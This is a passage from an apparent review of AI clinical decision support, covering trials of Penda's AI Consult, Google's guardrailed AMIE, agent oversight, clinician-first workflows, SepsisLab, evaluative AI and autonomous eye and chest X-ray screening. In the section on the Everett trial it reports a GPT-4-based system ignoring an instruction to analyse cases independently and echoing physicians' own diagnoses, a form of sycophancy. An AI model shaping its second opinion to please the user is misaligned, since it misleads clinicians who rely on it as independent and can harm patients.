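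From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions below are for the main period, which began on 1 March.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Visits with an error when the last response was green | Visits with an error when the last response was red |
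|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 30.7% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 33.6% | 68.1% |

These are relative reductions. For treatment, they imply that the raters found errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The last two columns show how reliable the colours were. Red indicated worse treatment plans, but the raters still found an error in a third of the plans that ended with a green tick. For tests, the colour gave no useful information.

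The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, when clinicians had training but no coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and in the comparison group, where the software ran silently so that Penda could count them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians, and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians were still formally free to refuse the advice, though refusing is less comfortable when an employer tracks how often they do it.

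Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign of learning. It may partly mean that clinicians learned what to write to avoid a red alert. The raters, too, could judge only the written record. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, against 490 in the comparison group. Some of the fall in history errors may therefore come from fuller notes rather than better questioning, though a clinician usually has to ask a question before she can record the answer.

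Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. At follow-up, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The physician raters agreed only fairly well on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In one case, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had produced several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In three others, the software could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

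### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Clinical officers at Penda then took part in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

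The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 at 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

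After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the direction of the result reversed. The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjustment mattered because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimated a plausible effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

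As in the earlier study, the written work improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the AI group had about 70% higher odds of having the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan judged appropriate. However, there was no clear change in several measures of what clinicians did for patients, including correct antibiotic use in patients with fever and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

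The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians at Penda were setting aside a good deal of sound advice, whereas the pharmacists who reviewed the hospital drug alerts rarely wanted prescribers to do anything else.

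That might explain why patients did no better. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to follow the software. Other explanations are possible. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, and many of the illnesses probably got better whatever the clinician did. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the control group may already have used the tool. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

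AI Consult did not save time in either study. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Penda gained a check on every visit, in clinics where a clinical officer often has no senior colleague to ask.

### Guardrailed AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text. In the version called guardrailed AMIE, the software takes the history, and a physician reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this asynchronous oversight because the physician does not have to be present during the interview.

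AMIE begins with broad questions about symptoms, past illnesses, drugs and family history. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will review the transcript. A separate program screens each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.

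After the interview, the software writes a standard clinical note with four parts: the patient's report, any measurements or observations, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and what to do next. The physician sees the note and message on one screen, beside the full transcript. She can edit both, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

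Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians took histories from actors playing the same cases, as did a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like AMIE, both groups had to withhold medical advice and leave the decision to an overseeing physician. The overseers did not know whether a person or the software had conducted the interview.

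AMIE covered 64.2% of the "red flag" symptoms, the warning signs that the case writers thought important to ask about. The two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to an automated comparison with the correct answers. In this setting, the overseeing physician received more evidence by giving up control over the questions.

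The comparison favours the software in some ways. The clinicians had no training in interviewing by text, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice while they interview. Nobody could examine a patient, and a good clinician would not ask about every red flag in a real consultation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### What a reviewer adds to a finished draft

The overseeing physicians approved AMIE's message to the patient, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases. Their review seems to have been more than a formality, since they edited often and considered many of their edits clinically important. But independent physicians found that the edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which they made it worse. The independent physicians also judged that the overseer had not edited the patient message appropriately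 in 43.3% of cases.

One explanation is that AMIE's diagnoses were usually good, which left more room to make them worse than to improve them. The overseers and the independent raters may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like. But edits to the human clinicians' drafts also failed to improve the diagnosis in at least 80% of cases, even though those drafts were weaker. The difficulty therefore seems to come at least partly from reviewing finished work.

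The transcript helped with one kind of mistake, where AMIE's notes got details wrong or left out something the patient had said. This happened sometimes, at about the same rate as in the clinicians' notes. In one case, the note missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who read the transcript could find that error, and Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected invented details.

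A transcript is less useful for finding questions that AMIE never asked. More than a third of the red-flag symptoms did not come up, and a reader would notice that one was missing only if she already had it in mind. Even then, she could not simply send the patient one question. In interviews after the study, overseers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact patients and escalate their care.

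AMIE's notes were also long, and physicians often shortened them by deleting the reasons for the proposed diagnoses. The next doctor would have less to read, but would find it harder to see why the software had ranked one diagnosis above another.

Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so this is a rough estimate. Review was tiring, probably because the notes were long.

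Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can correct a reply or take over the conversation while the patient is still there to answer. At K Health, an online clinic, a chatbot takes the first history and suggests diagnoses, then a clinician reviews the transcript and deals with the patient. Both arrangements let a doctor ask her own questions but take more of her time, which is why Vedadi and colleagues prefer later review.

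### Agents inside the health record

An agent that works inside the health record could read the notes, order a test, wait for the result, draft a referral and book the appointment, asking for approval only at chosen points. Korom and colleagues describe a possible next stage for tools like AI Consult, in which agents carry out actions in the record after a clinician confirms them.

Evidence from live use is scarce. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, note that research on such agents still consists largely of experiments and benchmark tests. They interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The answers were mostly expectations, because the questions about agents concerned abilities that the participants' current tools lacked.

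Participants were fairly comfortable with the idea of delegating scheduling, documentation and coordination, but more worried about delegating tasks that involve risk or clinical judgement. They hoped to save time but expected to spend some of it checking. One nurse said of automatic documentation that she would "still want to check what the system actually entered". Mache and colleagues call this second-order workload, the work of supervising a task rather than doing it. It might have no clear end, unlike reviewing a single note. Another nurse worried about being unable to switch off after a shift while the software kept running.

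To supervise an agent, a clinician needs to know its current state, what it has already done, what it will do next and when it will stop. On the surgical ward, the display might show the doctor that the agent is waiting for a lactate result, that it has added "suspected sepsis" to the notes, that it will draft an antibiotic order if the result is high, and that it will stop and call her if the blood pressure falls further.

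The interviews support most of this list. One nurse wanted to know what the system had done and where it had made changes, especially ones that affected the patient. Others wanted to know why it was acting and what they could do if they disagreed. Participants also asked for rules about which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval, and when a person must step in. Their wish to intervene implies that they would also need advance notice of the next step, because a doctor can't prevent an order that has already gone through.

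Even a complete list of actions would leave out evidence that the agent never searched for. One remedy is to have the software report gaps in its information. MedGPT Clinical Explorer, which plans treatment for complex lung cancer, lists missing information that could change the plan, along with what should be done for each possible answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested it with 250 physicians, who wrote 2,250 plans from fixed case files. Expert panels had defined what a good plan for each case should contain. On a 100-point scale, the physicians' plans averaged 66.3 with the system, 61.1 with a search tool that used the same medical sources and 53.4 with no help.

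The scale measures how complete a written plan is, and Wang and colleagues did not study effects on patients. Some of the authors worked for the system's maker. Still, a list of open questions shows a reviewer what remains to be checked, which an ordinary summary does not. On the ward, a doctor who read "drain fluid not checked" would know where to look, but the software would list that only if it had considered bleeding.

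### Time and coverage against control over the evidence

Clinicians lose control over the evidence, but how much this matters depends on what they would have collected themselves. AMIE asked about more warning signs than the clinicians did, so an overseer who took every history herself might well know less. A patient who would otherwise wait days for an appointment could be clearly better off with a thorough interview by software, followed by a physician's review.

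The case for a text interview is weaker on the surgical ward. Much of the important evidence there comes from examining the patient's abdomen, listening to them speak and checking the drain, and a doctor is close enough to do all three. A text interview would miss most of this, and a confused patient might answer badly. If the software saves the doctor ten minutes and she therefore doesn't go to the bedside, the hospital loses its best evidence.

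Software can also repeat an omission on a large scale. One doctor may forget to ask about blood thinners while her colleague remembers, so the mistake affects only some patients and someone may notice the difference. If an agent's instructions leave the question out, every history it takes will have the same gap, so no single note will stand out. A hospital could look for such gaps by having clinicians take fresh histories from a small random sample of patients, without first seeing the software's version, and comparing the two. This would take up some of the time saved, but it would check whether the software asks the right questions as well as whether its notes are accurate.

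## Collaborative workflows that join software to the clinician's reasoning

In a collaborative workflow, the doctor compares her own reasoning about a case with the software's before she decides. She does this as part of ordinary care, rather than as an occasional check on a sample of patients. The software may be only a chatbot into which she has pasted the notes.

On the surgical ward, the junior doctor is still trying to tell sepsis from bleeding. Software could join her reasoning in four main ways.

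| Form | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Software first | Lists likely diagnoses from the case notes | Reads the list, then writes her own diagnosis |
| Clinician first | Gives its diagnoses after she has given hers | Writes "bleeding, possibly sepsis", reads the software's list, then keeps or changes her answer |
| Synthesis | Sets out where the two agree and disagree, and criticises each diagnosis | Reads the comparison and can question it |
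| Evidence without a recommendation | Lists findings for and against any diagnosis she proposes | Proposes diagnoses, weighs the findings and draws the conclusion |

A synthesis can follow either order, so one product may use several of these forms. The last form only loosely fits the definition of a collaborative workflow, because the software never gives an answer that the doctor could compare with her own.

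### Whether the software or the clinician goes first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads the software's suggestion of sepsis before thinking about the case may never seriously consider bleeding. If she commits to a diagnosis first, she has an independent view to compare with the software's, but the software hasn't saved her the work of reaching it.

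*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings), almost all in internal medicine. The researchers customised GPT-4 through written instructions alone, without retraining it. They used the same written cases and one-hour limit as Goh and colleagues.

Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. Those in the AI-second group answered first, using ordinary sources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the software's analysis, and had to keep or revise their answers. The system could also produce a synthesis, a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of each. Physicians in both groups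 could then question the system about anything in its analysis.

Two graders marked each case without knowing where the answers came from. With usual resources alone, the average score was 75%.

| Group | Physicians | Completed cases | Average score | Gain over usual resources (95% confidence interval) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 10 min 31 s |
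| AI second | 43 | 146 | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 11 min 28 s |

The software alone averaged 87% over 30 sampled responses. Its median was 89.5%, probably the source of the 90% in the paper's abstract. Its lead over the physicians who worked with it could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that physicians with the software did better than the software alone.

Overall, the AI-first order scored 3 points higher than the other order, but this difference could have been due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

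The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, because the trial had no separate group working without software. The 6.8-point gain is therefore how much those same physicians improved after seeing the software's analysis, and some of it may come from taking a second look at the case. The trial could have measured that effect with a group that reviewed its answers without software.

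Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the improvement, because physicians with an ordinary chatbot had gained almost nothing in the earlier trial. This is plausible, but other things had also changed. Only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the case. The new trial had no group using an unmodified chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of the workflow from the effect of practice.

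In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, and the number of perfect scores went from 61 to 88. The software seems to have helped mainly by improving physicians' worst answers. In the 8%, physicians replaced a better answer with a worse one, so committing to an answer first did not always protect good judgement. Almost all participants (96% to 97%) nevertheless said that the software's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

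### When the clinician's answer changes the software's

The model's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Transcripts suggested that it often didn't, so Everett and colleagues sampled 58 cases, half from each group, and checked how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list.

When the software had already received the physician's three answers, all three appeared in its own response in 48% of cases. In the AI-first group, the software responded without those answers, and its responses were compared with those of physicians who had answered the same cases in the other group. All three answers matched in 3% of cases. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the software had received the physician's answers and 24% when it had not. The clinician's input had therefore changed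 the software's response, despite an explicit instruction to prevent this. Everett and colleagues link the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human approval can encourage.

The researchers planned this analysis only after the trial, drew the sample from two of the six cases, and used another language model to match the diagnoses. They did not show that the altered lists were worse. Even so, the difference is large enough to undermine the idea that the software's list is a second opinion. If the junior doctor types "bleeding" and then sees "bleeding" on the list, she may take it as independent confirmation even though the software has partly repeated what she wrote.

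The system in the trial received the case and the physician's answers in one message, so the independence of its analysis depended on the model following an instruction. A safer design would give the software only the case notes, store its analysis, and reveal it once the physician has committed to her own, so that neither could influence the other before the comparison.

The system also failed to follow other instructions, leaving out the synthesis in 10% of AI-second cases. It could give different diagnoses for the same case, and it once described a temperature of 99.6°F as a fever. When a physician noticed that mistake, the model immediately accepted the correction, but this is reassuring only if it would have rejected a wrong correction.

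### The rule of disagreement

When a synthesis reveals that doctor and software disagree, somebody still has to settle the case. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, begin with disagreements between doctors. Two physicians with similar training and the same evidence are peers. If they reach different conclusions, each has grounds to doubt her own view until they have compared reasons. One may then persuade the other, or they may decide they need another test.

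According to Kempt and Nagel, software cannot take part in this exchange. A doctor may be able to find out which inputs raised a score, but she has to supply the medical reasoning when she interprets them. She can't test the diagnosis by arguing with the software. If she rejects the diagnosis, she has to justify disagreeing with an opinion that came without reasons.

They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", which requires the physician in charge to get a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her initial diagnosis. If the system agrees with her, she doesn't have to do anything more.

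Suppose the junior doctor diagnoses bleeding because the blood pressure is falling and the drain fluid is red. The software, given the same notes, returns "sepsis". Under the rule, she calls the surgical registrar, a more senior doctor, who examines the patient and asks how bleeding would explain the fever. The junior doctor answers that a mild fever is common after surgery. If the registrar is persuaded, the patient goes back to theatre on the judgement of two doctors who can both explain it. If he favours sepsis, they can argue about the evidence or order a test to distinguish the two diagnoses. The rule allows them to give fluids and take blood cultures in the meantime.

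Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician consults a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. They argue that the first physician should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer explain it or take responsibility for it.

One objection is that the software may be more accurate than either doctor. Kempt and Nagel reply that following it for its accuracy would pick a diagnosis but leave the disagreement unresolved, and that the physician must still make her own diagnosis, however good the software's record. Someone who cares chiefly about the patient's recovery may not accept this. The rule helps patients only if the second doctor is good at the cases on which the first doctor and the software disagree, which are likely to be hard.

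Language models complicate the argument because they give written reasons and respond to objections, so they seem to offer the exchange that Kempt and Nagel thought impossible. However, a model that shifts its answer towards whatever the doctor has written is a poor substitute for a colleague who will keep disagreeing.

The effect on workload depends on how often doctors already get second opinions. Kempt and Nagel discuss breast screening in Germany, where a second expert checks every first reading. If software replaced the second reader and disagreed with the first in, say, 8% of 1,000 scans, doctors would make 1,080 readings instead of 2,000. On a ward where doctors seldom ask for second opinions, the same rate of disagreement would add 80 calls for every 1,000 diagnoses, some of them in the middle of the night. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up much of the software's speed,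 and they would relax it where no doctor is available.

The rule also does nothing when the doctor and the software make the same mistake. Everett and colleagues found that a system is more likely to agree with the doctor once it has seen her answer, so showing it her answer would make the rule fail without warning in some of the cases where she most needs a colleague. The rule therefore works properly only if the software reaches its diagnosis without seeing hers.

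### Help before the verdict

Some clinicians would rather get no conclusion from the software at all. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis alert in Epic, a common electronic health record. All six ignored the alert, which they found inaccurate, hard to interpret and often late. An emergency physician said relying on it would put her department three to four hours behind. Sometimes the alert appeared after staff had diagnosed sepsis and started treatment, and hospital policy still required them to respond to it.

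A better algorithm might fix some of this, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that the software was helping with the wrong step. Clinicians form hypotheses, gather data and test the hypotheses before they decide, but the alert addressed only the decision. The clinicians saw it as a competitor and wanted instead a prompt to consider sepsis and advice on which test to order next.

Zhang and colleagues built SepsisLab, a prototype that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the estimate is, and recommends up to five missing tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Before deciding whether to order a lactate test, for instance, a clinician can click on it to see how much the result would probably narrow the range of predictions.

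The software uses two measures of uncertainty. To decide whether it needs more data, it calculates the entropy of the predicted probability *p*:

*e* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a yes/no prediction, calculated with natural logarithms, is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and falls to 0.33 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. The software recommends tests when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. To rank them, it fills in the missing results with many plausible values and measures the spread of the predictions, *U*. For each missing test *i*, it then simulates 500 possible results and averages the spread that would remain, *U*ᵢ. The test with the largest reduction, *U* − *U*ᵢ, ranks first.

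Zhang and colleagues tested the model on past hospital records and found that it performed almost as well with a small share of the laboratory results as with all of them. They measured how well it ranked patients with sepsis above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% that the software selected and 0.90 with all of them.

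The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten sets of patient data and liked it. All of them said they would use the test recommendations, although one warned against showing too much information at once. Their approval shows that Zhang and colleagues understood the complaints they had collected, but the study did not measure whether the prototype improved the clinicians' decisions.

SepsisLab leaves the final judgment to the clinician but influences what she investigates, because it ranks tests by how much they would reduce the uncertainty in its sepsis prediction. On the surgical ward, it might rank lactate first, and it would have no basis for suggesting a look at the drain, since it does not assess bleeding. A doctor who followed its list carefully could become very sure about the sepsis risk while learning little about whether the patient was bleeding.

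### Evidence for and against the doctor's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", software that helps clinicians examine whichever hypothesis they choose. He introduces the idea through two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and adding an explanation usually means adding arguments for the software's own recommendation.

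In his example, a doctor diagnoses a skin lesion from an image and some details about the patient. The tool highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then see the evidence for and against melanoma before deciding.

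Miller argues that this fits the way experts think. They usually form an early idea by intuition and then look for evidence to confirm or refute it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept all options open did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that supplies such evidence on request would support this habit, whereas a recommendation might give the doctor something else to fix on.

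An evaluative tool can calculate the evidence with a "weight of evidence" model, which *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies to images of skin cancer. The weight of a finding is the logarithm of its frequency ratio, which is its frequency when the hypothesis is true divided by its frequency when the hypothesis is false. If red drain fluid occurs in 60% of patients who are bleeding and 10% of those who are not, the ratio is 6 and the weight is about 1.8, which supports bleeding. If fever occurs in 20% of patients who are bleeding and 50% of those who are not, the ratio is 0.4 and the weight is about −0.9, which counts against bleeding. If the two findings are independent within each group, the weights can be added, and together they multiply the odds of bleeding by 2.4. A tool that displayed this total would be close to making a recommendation, so an evaluative tool might show only the separate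 weights.

The early evidence for evaluative AI is discouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which it did not improve decisions and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. Miller had already acknowledged that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably demand more mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when the person responsible for the result has time to explore.

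The approach also relies on the doctor to think of the right diagnosis. If she never thinks of bleeding, she won't ask for the evidence about it. Miller's shortlist of likely diagnoses addresses this, but it brings back a little of the steering he wanted to remove.

### The patient's part

None of these workflows has included the patient, who has the most at stake. Salloch and Eriksen, in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, argue that patients should help to interpret the software's output. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together treat each other as "fellow workers", listening to one another and accepting that the others may raise valid points. In shared decision-making, doctors usually ask patients for their values and preferences. Salloch and Eriksen also want patients to question the reasoning and contribute knowledge.

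They expect this to reduce automation bias. A doctor who knows that her patient will ask why she agrees with the software's output has to find a reason of her own. Patients also have information that the software lacks. Some programs estimate the risk that a person will misuse opioids, and a high score can lead a doctor to disbelieve someone who is in real pain. Treating the patient's account as evidence gives the doctor something to weigh against the score.

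Salloch and Eriksen's proposal does not require patients to know much medicine, and they think a simple account of how the software works may be enough explanation. A few days after her operation, the surgical patient could not say whether a lactate level suggests sepsis. But if the doctor explained that the software recommended restarting her anticoagulant tablets to prevent clots, she might well ask whether her daily injections were for the same thing, which would expose the dangerous combination of drugs.

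The greater difficulty may be that the doctor herself cannot tell why the software produced its result. A patient's question might then prompt her to think again, or to invent a convincing reason. Salloch and Eriksen infer the benefit of such questions partly from research in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to explain themselves. They also acknowledge that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by making users more accountable had little success. Conversation with a patient could work better, because the patient can respond to a weak answer, but they offer no trial that tests this.

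Time pressure limits the proposal more severely. On the night the surgical patient deteriorates, she is confused and the doctor may have only minutes. Salloch and Eriksen recognise that some patients cannot take part, and say that joint reasoning has to fit with other demands such as efficiency. This is sensible, but it leaves the doctor to judge when she may skip the conversation, and a busy doctor can nearly always find a reason to skip it. On the ward, the doctor could ask the nurse or a relative what has changed since supper, treat the emergency, and go through the decision with the patient once the confusion has cleared. The proposal better suits planned decisions, such as whether to take a drug for years.

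### The effort that shared reasoning takes

Collaborative workflows require more of the clinician's judgement than the other designs do. A doctor can dismiss a conventional alert with a click or approve an integrative system's draft after reading it. In a clinician-first workflow, she has to write down what she thinks and why, read the software's criticism, and decide again. Her first answer is kept, so she and her colleagues can see later whether the software changed her mind for better or worse.

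In the trial, AI-second cases took about a minute longer than AI-first cases, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant. On a ward, the doctor would also need time to type in the case, unless the software drew on the patient's record and the doctor accepted whatever it selected.

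Mental effort may be harder to get than time. Miller describes experiments that tried to make people think, for example by having them decide before they saw a recommendation. These methods slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation to the work of weighing evidence. A doctor who pastes in the case and copies the synthesis follows the steps of a collaborative workflow but contributes almost nothing to it.

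In an emergency, deliberate reasoning can also interfere with skill. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) observed 14 teams, each with an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic nurse, managing a simulated case of malignant hyperthermia, a life-threatening reaction to anaesthesia. The seven teams that had a decision support prototype reached decisions in more similar ways, and their nurses had a larger role, which could help if the anaesthetist has missed something. However, the software also created friction between step-by-step analysis and the intuition experienced staff rely on under pressure. The study is too small to give firm estimates, but its observations are worth following up.

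There is not yet good evidence that clinicians score higher when they record their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the software's opinion first did at least as well as those who committed first, and the software alone did no worse than physicians using it. The argument for the extra step rests on information that the written cases left out. On the ward, the doctor has seen the drain and heard the patient's muddled speech, so comparing her diagnosis with the software's brings in that information. A hospital could reasonably ask her to record her diagnosis first whenever a patient deteriorates for no clear reason and is stable enough to allow a few minutes' thought, and not require this for routine prescriptions.

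## Automated systems that decide without a clinician

In an automated design, no clinician takes part in the individual case, so nobody compares their own diagnosis with the software's. Most automated systems do one narrow job rather than handling a case from first symptom to treatment. Some issue a finding, such as whether a photograph of the eye shows damage from diabetes. Others control a treatment from minute to minute, as some ventilators do, or issue an order, such as a repeat prescription.

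An automated system's task affects how much harm a mistake can do before anyone notices it. A wrong finding may delay a referral by a year. A wrong ventilator setting affects the patient's next breath, though an alarm may sound within minutes. A wrongly renewed prescription can keep a patient on an unsuitable drug for up to three months.

### Findings: diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is easiest to treat early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but in the United States fewer than half have them on schedule. The makers of IDx-DR designed it so that staff in a primary care office could test for the disease.

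An operator with about four hours' training takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the images are sharp, well exposed and aimed at the right area. If they are not, it prompts the operator to try again or to use drops that widen the pupils. A second algorithm has separate detectors for the typical signs of disease, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines their outputs into a single result, either positive or negative for more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others return for screening in a year. The US authorisation covers only people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

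*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the software's maker. For 819 participants, the researchers could compare the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider photographs and a scan of the retina. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

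The 25 missed patients would have gone home with a reassuring result, but none of them had the most advanced form of the disease. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff and partly to a stricter comparison, since the reading centre's images covered more than twice as much of the retina.

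Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. A practice needs a plan for patients the software can't assess. It also needs to remember that the software's makers did not design it to find glaucoma or macular degeneration, and that patients told their eye test was clear may not know this. The software did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration.

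IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). It sends its result directly to the health record (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). Competitors include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients, though several of the authors work for its maker. The maker of LumineticsCore has also developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a 2023 test of this version at eight American practices. More clinics could afford this version, which needs only one photograph per eye, but it captures less of the retina.

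### Findings: normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by Oxipit, is more selective. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it classes the image as normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It has a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in Europe. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that argues against fully autonomous medical AI, calls ChestLink the first certified autonomous system in medical imaging. According to the commentary, ChestLink has 99.9% sensitivity and reports 36.4% of normal X-rays unaided.

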